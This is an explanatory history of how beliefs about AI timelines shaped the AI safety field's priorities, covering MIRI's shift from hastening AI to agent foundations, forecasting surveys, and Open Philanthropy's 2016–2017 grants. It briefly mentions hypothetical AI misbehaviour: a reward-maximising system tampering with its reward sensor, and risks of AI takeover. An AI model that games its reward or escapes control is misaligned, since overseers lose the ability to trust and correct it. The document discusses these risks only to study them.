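# How past beliefs about AI timelines shaped the priorities of the AI safety field

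## What AI timelines are and how they can change priorities

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep very capable AI systems from doing great harm, have argued about timelines since about 2000 because so many of their other decisions depend on them. A group that expects human-level AI in fifty years has time to train students and develop theory, while a group that expects it in five has to rely on the people, companies and methods that already exist. The field's expected dates have moved several times since 2000, and its research, publishing, funding and politics have also changed, but the shifts in dates did not necessarily cause those changes.

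Two organisations and a movement come up throughout this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit whose stated mission is to address the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Much of the field's money and many of its people came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

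### What a single year can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Someone who predicts "AGI in 2040" may mean that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, which makes 2040 the median date. They may instead mean that 2040 is the most likely single year, the mode. Or they may think 2040 is rather early and name it as a warning that people should be ready by then. For the same forecaster, these three dates can be many years apart, because a typical forecaster's probabilities peak early and then decline slowly over a long range of later dates. A timeline is therefore best stated as a probability distribution, which gives a chance for each date and some chance of "much later" or "never".

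In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee well known for believing in short timelines. Kokotajlo had published his probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who understood this distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, and that this is a better summary than "four years".

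Newspapers have misreported changes in AI timelines. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. By then, Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers announced that it had postponed its doomsday. They had compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and some had implied more confidence about 2027 than the group ever had. The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all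 tasks would exist before 2028.

A forecast date can also depend on a condition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in spring 2026 its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. That date assumed AGI would arrive before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 was closer to 40% (half of 80%). The panel's definition of AGI was AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This requires less ability than Kokotajlo's "top human experts", yet the panel's date was still some twenty years later than his at the time, so differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between forecasts.

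### AGI and transformative AI

Forecasts of AI timelines differ partly because they use different definitions. When Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he found that forecasters rarely said precisely what they were forecasting, so two of their dates might not refer to the same event. He defined one common target, "high-level machine intelligence", as AI that could match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of those numbers changes the forecast date. His own 70% interval for its arrival ran from 10 to 120 years. Later forecasts were more elaborate, but they still depended on the choice of target. The "biological anchors" model of 2020, for example, started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs.

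*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably qualify if it did all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that remakes the world, or if it could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that then made up most of the world's full-time employment. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would probably qualify too if they drove a change of that size by themselves. AGI would very likely count as transformative. But the definition does not mention human abilities, so an AI that lacks many of them could still qualify, and transformative AI could come before AGI.

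The standard for transformative AI is high. Many readers thought the term meant the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) tried to correct them with a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed those measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

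The difference matters more now that some people think AGI has arrived. Ord mentions a *Nature* article of February 2026 which argued that existing AI already counts as AGI. Someone can accept that and still expect transformative AI to be more than a decade away. Ord's own median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He argues that the date that matters for planning is the one after which the world changes so much that existing plans stop working.

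### How an expected date can change a plan

AI timelines most directly affect which research can finish in time. Ord discussed this in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparably bad. Work on a distant danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness: the researcher may pick the wrong risk, or the wrong part of it, or do what others would have done anyway. Other work gains from an early start, because the benefits of recruiting people, raising money and finding out which problems matter compound over time. So does research that has to go through stages in sequence, since extra staff can't do much to shorten it. The surveys Ord relied on put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. At that distance, he thought, specific research might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, while work that made the field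 grow might be worth ten times as much. If human-level AI is close, the advice reverses, because growth no longer has time to produce results and the danger is near enough to study directly.

Timelines also affect which kind of AI is worth studying. If AGI is five years away, it will probably resemble the systems that companies now sell, so experiments on those systems are informative. If it is forty years away, its design is very hard to predict, and the case is stronger for theory that would hold whatever the design. MIRI's agent foundations research, mathematical work on how an idealised reasoning agent should think and decide, was theory of this kind. The choice also depends on how someone expects AGI to be built. Someone who expects it soon, but from a method nobody has yet invented, has little reason to study current models.

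Timelines also affect whom it makes sense to influence. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), gave an 85% chance that any AGI built before 2030 would come from an organisation already trying to build it. There were fewer than fifteen of these, so it made sense to try to influence the companies directly. He thought national policy would probably be too slow to do much good by then. For AGI after 2030, he gave an 80% chance that some governments would be in the race, and recommended working with them and building a safety community in China. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) extends the same reasoning to 2045, when it rates China and the United States about equally likely to lead. Campos's argument implies that short timelines are a reason against focusing on national legislation, yet much of the field turned to government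 just as its timelines were shortening, so timelines can't fully explain that turn.

How fast funders should spend depends on when they expect AGI. Money spent now buys research that may be ready if AGI comes early, while money invested now buys more research later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* models this choice. In its model, a philanthropist who thinks AGI is very unlikely this decade should spend nothing on research yet. Spending should rise to about 3% of capital a year within a few decades of the median estimate for AGI's arrival, then fall again if that date passes without AGI. When funders were collectively spending at most 3% a year, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that they should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

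Timelines also affect whether safety researchers should publish their findings. A discovery that helps people understand an AI system may also help them build a stronger one. If little time is left before AGI, a result that brings it forward by six months takes away much of that time. But secrecy slows other safety researchers, who are short of time as well. Campos raised a similar concern about publicity. Explaining why AI is dangerous is hard without explaining why it is powerful, so a public warning might draw governments into the race. He was only 60% confident that this risk mattered more on short timelines.

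Last, a near date can persuade people that technical work alone will not be enough. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, needs some unknown number of years. If AGI will arrive before that research is done, someone has to slow AI down. MIRI decided by January 2024 that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough, and made public communication and policy its priority. Lifland and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their new dates in November 2026, and called for a pause or a deliberate slowing of frontier development. But the conclusion depends on how long alignment will take as well as on when AGI will arrive, so a researcher who comes to think alignment is harder than it seemed will also turn to politics, even if their expected date for AGI stays the same.

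### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, one research programme needs 15 years and another needs 4, and neither is worth anything unless it finishes before AGI. Each programme's expected value is *V* × (1 − *p*), where *V* is the value of finishing in time and *p* is the chance that AGI arrives before the programme ends. A forecaster's timeline then shortens sharply.

| | Before | After |
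|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within 15 years | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the 15-year programme finishes first | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of AGI within 4 years | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the 4-year programme finishes first | 95% | 80% |

The change halves the long programme's expected value and reduces the short one's by about a sixth. Before the change, the long programme was the better choice if its results would be worth at least 1.19 times as much as the short one's (95 divided by 80). Afterwards, they must be worth at least twice as much. A director who thought them worth one and a half times as much should switch to the short programme, while one who thought them worth three times as much should continue with the long one, even though it will now probably fail.

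Ord makes the same calculation about writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He once thought there wasn't time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

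The example leaves out how much a given piece of work matters in each case, which Forethought calls leverage and multiplies by the probability of that case. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them counts for more, but if it comes late, the field will have had more time to raise money and learn what works. Forethought roughly estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, provided AI does not take over in either case. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks many experienced researchers could manage that but funders mostly could not, because only so much money can be spent well in two years. A researcher and a funder with the same timelines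 can therefore reasonably prepare for different dates.

The invented shift is also large. In a comment on Campos's post, alexrjl objected that moving a median by two years changes the probability that AGI arrives by any particular year by only a few percentage points, which is rarely enough to overturn a plan. simeon_c agreed that big funders should plan for the whole distribution, but thought this too demanding for individuals, who would do better to pick a deadline and work to it. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had gone further that July in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, where he doubted that more work on timelines would help as much as people supposed. He has since disowned the post because he now thinks most policymakers act only when they believe a matter is urgent.

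### Deciding whether a date was the cause

All this shows how a belief about timelines *could* change priorities. To judge whether it did in a particular case, one can ask whether the belief changed before the priority did, whether the organisation named the belief as a reason (preferably at the time), and what other causes were present, such as new money, the loss of staff, a failed project or a burst of public attention.

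The order of events can rule out some explanations. According to MIRI's 2024 account, it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to governance and public communication in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The public attention that followed may well help explain the turn to governance, but it can't explain the research cutback, which began earlier.

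Stated reasons are better evidence when they include what would have happened otherwise. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that if he hadn't believed there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. Most statements are less helpful. For example, MIRI said in its April 2024 newsletter that it had lost hope of humanity solving alignment "in time" and had gained some hope of international agreements. Those are two separate reasons, and "in time" could mean that MIRI expected AGI sooner, thought alignment was harder, or both.

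People's work can also influence their timelines. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but in the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts he attributes the change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

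## From hastening AI to studying its foundations, 2000–2014

MIRI began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He called the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", and he had wanted to hasten it since he was a teenager. In 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web page that offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

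### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Some of the dates Yudkowsky gave in those years were forecasts, and others were targets. In September 1999 he told a mailing list that AI researchers would take until 2020 if he wasn't running things, and that he would like to have it done by 2005 (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: Singularity?*). He then explained why he was in a hurry in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. His median for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, had been 2012, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, but recent breakthroughs and investments had moved the median to 2010 or earlier.

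He thought nanotechnology would soon lead to a war that might kill everyone, so on these numbers AI would arrive about ten years too late. He therefore set 2010 as the target for finishing a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design until it surpassed people, and said 2005 would be better. He ruled out uploading because he thought it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up than AI. He proposed an open-source AI project that companies would build an industry around, as they had around the Web, and guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start.

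Yudkowsky wrote at the time that 2005 and 2010 were deadlines and not the most likely dates, though people sometimes treat them as failed predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) put claims like Yudkowsky's in a separate category called plans, where someone asserts that a particular scheme will succeed if people carry it out.

A year later, in January 2001, he did make a forecast. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he expected the Singularity around 2008, with a range that went up to 2020, and thought 2025 ridiculously late. His correspondent remembered him saying 2035 and then 2025 in earlier years. Yudkowsky had moved the date up mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it would need by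 three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, he argued, so the brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast processor could do one step at a time. He added that nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI had all moved faster than he expected, but this influenced his forecast less than his own ideas about how to build a mind.

A near deadline was a reason to build AI quickly only if the AI would be good for people. Yudkowsky believed it would be, because he thought greater intelligence brought greater morality. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs his 1997 argument. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, nobody has a reason to prefer one action to another, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. They had failed to discover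 it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they needed a superintelligence to find it, and once the superintelligence knew what was right, it would do it. He later saw a gap in this argument, which assumes that a reason able to compel any mind would be what people mean by "right".

### The reversal of 2002–2003

Yudkowsky took about two years to give up the belief. The change began in 2000 with a small worry, described in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret his help. So he began to work out how to write a morality into an AI as a fallback. The result was *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long analysis of the goals and design a benevolent AI would need. "Friendly AI" was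 his name for what the field now calls alignment.

At first this barely changed his plans. He dropped the open-source project, but he still thought time was short and that the institute should start programming as soon as it had enough money, as he recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

A science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write finally changed his mind. The plot involved a physical effect that forced events toward a particular outcome without any thought behind it. He already knew that natural selection and human intelligence did something similar, and this third example led him to a general category he named an optimization process, meaning anything that narrows the future to a small range of outcomes. Those outcomes need not be good. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that he then looked back at his 1997 design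 and saw that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, converting everything in reach into generic tools such as computers with no programs to run. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he dates this realization to late 2002 and says he concluded that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write code. MIRI dates its own turn to alignment to around 2003.

He reversed course because his beliefs about what a superintelligence would do had changed, not because his timelines had. He never says in his account that he had come to expect AI later or sooner. His last dated forecast before the reversal was for 2008, and if he still believed anything like that in late 2002, he thought he had only about six years left. He had always treated a near date as a reason to hurry, but now he stopped while the date was still near. In December 2002 he was also still writing that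 Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, "goes on ticking".

The evidence is good but imperfect. Yudkowsky wrote the essays some six years after the events and warns in them that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the years. One reader who remembered the period placed the change about a year earlier. But Yudkowsky's emails from 1999 and 2001 confirm how soon he expected AI before the reversal, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) confirms what he was working on afterwards. It proposes that a Friendly AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

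### Building a community, 2006–2012

The institute had decided that it didn't know how to build a safe AI, and hardly anyone was working on the problem, so from about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into finding people who could work out how. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, taught courses in clear reasoning and helped to create the website LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's essays attracted many readers. It hoped that people who learned to reason carefully would take the danger seriously, and that some of them would work on it or give money.

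Recruiting through essays is slow, because a reader who found them at eighteen might take ten years to become a useful researcher. The strategy therefore made most sense if AGI was at least a couple of decades away. That fits Ord's later argument that early effort on a distant risk should go into growing the field. But the strategy is only weak evidence that the institute expected AGI to be that far off, since with few staff and little money it would probably have had to recruit first whatever date it expected.

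Some people thought there wasn't time for this work. When Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so someone else would build AGI before anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first. He thought a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to affect the future at all. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete AGI design in front of them. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness constrained the whole design and couldn't be added afterwards, and that researchers couldn't see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and how much time they had. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no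 point in being first to build an AI that has a bad outcome.

Legg based his objection on timelines. Yudkowsky thought the problem was equally hard however little time there was, and he didn't answer Legg by claiming that AGI was far away.

### Agent foundations, 2013–2014

In early 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI, handed its conference and reasoning courses to other organisations, and concentrated on mathematical research. That May its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that AI was so hard to forecast because a major disruption could change everything over such long time scales. One disruption he listed was a tipping point at which AI became profitable enough to attract heavy investment. Looking back in 2016, he thought this had arguably been happening in 2013.

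MIRI's rules still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human AI itself if necessary. A small nonprofit would need a long time to work out the theory and then build the machine, and would need everyone else to progress slowly.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the agent foundations agenda in 2014. They asked, among other things, how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how people could build an agent that lets them correct it. They also asked how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, which matters because the institute had always expected a powerful AI to redesign itself.

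Suppose an agent takes an action only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could predict them all it would already be as smart as the successor. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
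2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The problem lies in the second step. Let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". To approve the successor, the agent must prove □φ → φ within *T* for every statement φ about the safety of an action. But Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, shows that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ. An agent that could prove its own system trustworthy about safety in general could therefore prove that any action was safe, including a disastrous one. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a strong system can prove a weaker one trustworthy. But that successor must then choose a still weaker system for the next generation, so an AI that is supposed to improve itself can prove less with each generation.

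A problem like this suits someone who expects advanced AI to be decades away. A solution would apply to any agent that reasons by proof, but before anyone could use it, researchers would have to extend it from proofs to probabilities, then to agents with limited computing time, and then turn it into software. MIRI's researchers liked to compare their work to computer chess. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match 47 years later.

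A long horizon made the agent foundations agenda more promising, but it probably wasn't the main reason MIRI chose it. Yudkowsky had already told Legg that the work was necessary however little time there was. MIRI kept agent foundations at the centre of its research until 2017, when it began a more engineering-heavy programme.

### What was known about forecasting

MIRI could find little evidence at the time against a long horizon, and little for a precise date. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed a database of predictions that MIRI's contractors had collected. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found that they had misread the spreadsheet. They had mistaken a column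 recording how each person arrived at a prediction for one recording whether that person was an expert.

The database also drew too heavily on a few groups. In his 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser sorted a version with 65 forecasts by who had made them. About 70% came from three groups: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle, and most of the interviews had appeared on LessWrong, so the record MIRI consulted came to a large extent from its own acquaintances.

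Surveys were somewhat better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reported four of them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought AI risk to a much wider audience. Across the four, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Muehlhauser gave most weight to the survey of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, because most other surveys had asked people who weren't AI scientists or who were already enthusiasts. Its medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2072, more than twenty years after the median, because some respondents gave very distant dates. Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to guess 10 to 50 years, because less seems too soon when nobody can see a path and more seems overconfident. The median published forecast had indeed moved later by about a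 year each year.

Sceptics of the time often said that AI researchers had always promised human-level AI within twenty years and had always been wrong. Muehlhauser found some truth in this for 1956 to 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, and by 1970 had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. But some of the most famous examples supported the sceptics less than they seemed to. *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists,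 42% thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away.

After that, the optimists mostly stopped making forecasts. The search used to build the database found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in one narrow field, so its collapse is weak evidence of how well people forecast AGI.

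Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters' arguments had much influence on the dates they gave. He sometimes changed a person's mind about part of their reasoning, such as how much to infer from past failed predictions, but their overall estimate hardly ever moved. He thought the same might be true of his own estimate.

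## Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI risk, 2015–2017

Muehlhauser's review of past forecasts informed Open Philanthropy's decision to make the risks of advanced AI a major funding priority. Open Philanthropy announced the decision in May 2016 and said it would devote more senior staff time to these risks that year than to any other cause. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had for years doubted the case for working on AI risk. In 2016 he thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but that it might well be more than a century away.

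### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky first heard Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007. He accepted that a powerful AI need not share human values, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. In 2012 he wrote a long criticism of MIRI. His best guess at the missing counterargument was that future AI would be a tool that gives people information to act on, rather than an agent that acts for itself.

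Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) describes how Holden Karnofsky stopped believing that there were strong hidden counterarguments to concerns about AI risk. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject, or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. The critics' objections seemed weak to Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument that AI could be built as a tool rather than an agent. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments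 didn't exist.

By early 2015 he already thought the risk was real. Over the rest of that year he changed his mind about when transformative AI might arrive, so a nearer date can't have been what first persuaded him. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview published that August, called the arrival of human-level AI highly uncertain but still favoured preparing for it, because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large.

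Karnofsky's main remaining doubt in early 2015 was whether the field still needed money. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for grants to researchers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. That was a lot for a field in which MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each spent about $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy helped fund the research programme that Musk's gift had started, and hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Oxford institute and the Future of Life Institute, to find out who else was working on the problem. Karnofsky came away thinking the problem was still badly neglected.

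### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

Karnofsky put limited weight on surveys. In the one that Muehlhauser trusted most, the median and mean dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI both fell inside Karnofsky's 20-year window, but he believed most respondents had answered without thinking much about it. Their dates might also be too early if they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they had extrapolated past progress without allowing for the researchers and money then entering the field. Estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power were no more useful, because affordable machines had perhaps matched it already and processing power was a poor guide to what AI could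 do.

Recent progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, influenced Karnofsky more. In an annual photo-labelling contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. One system had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, without separate tuning for each game. A single, fairly simple method was working on very different tasks. Transformative AI was probably far off if every human skill needed its own specialised insight, but if a few general methods were enough, it might take only one to three more breakthroughs as broad as deep learning. Karnofsky thought nothing known about AI or the brain could settle which was true.

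To judge how likely the faster route was, he relied on Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list wasn't obviously long, several problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the researchers' guesses pointed to a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

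Karnofsky acknowledged that this evidence was weak. The three advisers were close friends of his, early in their careers and not a representative sample. Because the list was unpublished, he didn't expect his post to convince many outsiders. He also worried that he was in an echo chamber, so Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it didn't know well for a conversation, and 25 agreed. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk hadn't thought much about the subject. The conversations showed that the plan didn't strike many researchers as absurd, but not that researchers agreed with the 10% figure.

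He said that a longer and more varied list of open problems would have lowered his estimate, as would more pessimistic guesses from the advisers. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, though someone who hadn't looked into either question might think the two developments about equally likely.

### What the date did in the argument

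Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built the estimate into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.
2. If it does arrive, it could cause a global catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because a capable system pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.
3. Few funders are trying to prevent this, and few of the people working on it know machine learning well.
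4. Some useful work is possible now. Even if that work fails, it will train people who can do better work later.

This argument works without a median date. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, work that matters only in that case has a tenth of the value it would have if the arrival were certain. To take priority, it must therefore have stakes more than ten times those of the alternatives. Karnofsky thought it easily did. The largest US policy changes that Open Philanthropy had considered were worth perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he was comparing them with a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He could think of nothing else as likely to change the world so much in the same period, with such a wide gap between the best and worst outcomes.

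Karnofsky also thought 10% was large enough to escape his 2012 objection to an argument from many of MIRI's supporters. They had told him that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, because someone who accepts it can be talked into almost anything by a stranger who promises a big enough reward. Karnofsky still rejected it, but he thought people could investigate a 10% probability and meaningfully distinguish it from 5%.

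The 20-year window also weakened his old objection to technical research, which was that AI would change so much before it became transformative that any work done now would be irrelevant. That is much less of a concern if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and a funder can reasonably choose projects for the cases in which they could help. He had also come to think that some technical problems were worth working on however long transformative AI took. For example, a system trained to maximise a numerical reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. His three advisers described several problems of this kind that June in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

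Karnofsky thought a twenty-year timeline was urgent for a philanthropist, because foundations often do their best work by helping a field or an institution grow, which can take decades to pay off. He would probably have kept AI as a lower-priority focus area without the 10% estimate, so the estimate affected the size of the commitment more than whether to make one. This fits the order in which his views changed. He gave no median of his own in these posts, and in 2025 Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* reopened the question of what Open Philanthropy had really believed.

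Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already led to inaccurate press stories. More publicity might bring premature regulation, which he expected to be unhelpful or worse in 2016, and might turn AI researchers against the subject. He also thought the money might be wasted, because catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent or the AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves.

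### The first grants

Few good grants were ready to make, so the work at first took mainly staff time, which was scarcer at Open Philanthropy than money. Dewey became the programme officer for AI and, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), described the strategy as building a field of researchers. Two of the biggest grants went to senior academics and their colleagues: Russell at the new Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in Montreal. Open Philanthropy also funded the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and it planned a fellowship for PhD students. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

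By then Open Philanthropy was using the forecast to assess individual grants. Dewey said that a major criterion was whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years, because Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the most difference in that scenario. He now gave the forecast as "by 2036", so that the date wouldn't move later as time passed.

Dewey argued that paying for professors and PhD students was among the best plans for an early arrival of AGI, though it seems better suited to a late one. These students already had most of the skills they needed and could start on the problem at once. His argument is reasonable if "early" means 15 or 20 years, which is enough time for a student to finish a doctorate and run a research group, but the plan would have been much worse for someone expecting AGI in five. Dewey was less sure how to build a field that studied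 what governments and companies should do about AI. No academic discipline seemed to contain such researchers, so the grants in this area were small experiments.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company less than two years old. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this partnership.

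Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by the board seat than by anything the money would buy. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top people, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It hoped to encourage alignment research inside OpenAI and make such research more respectable elsewhere.

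Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant partly in terms of timelines. It wrote that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. It added that nobody can plan well more than ten years ahead, so being able to react to events was worth more than any particular line of research.

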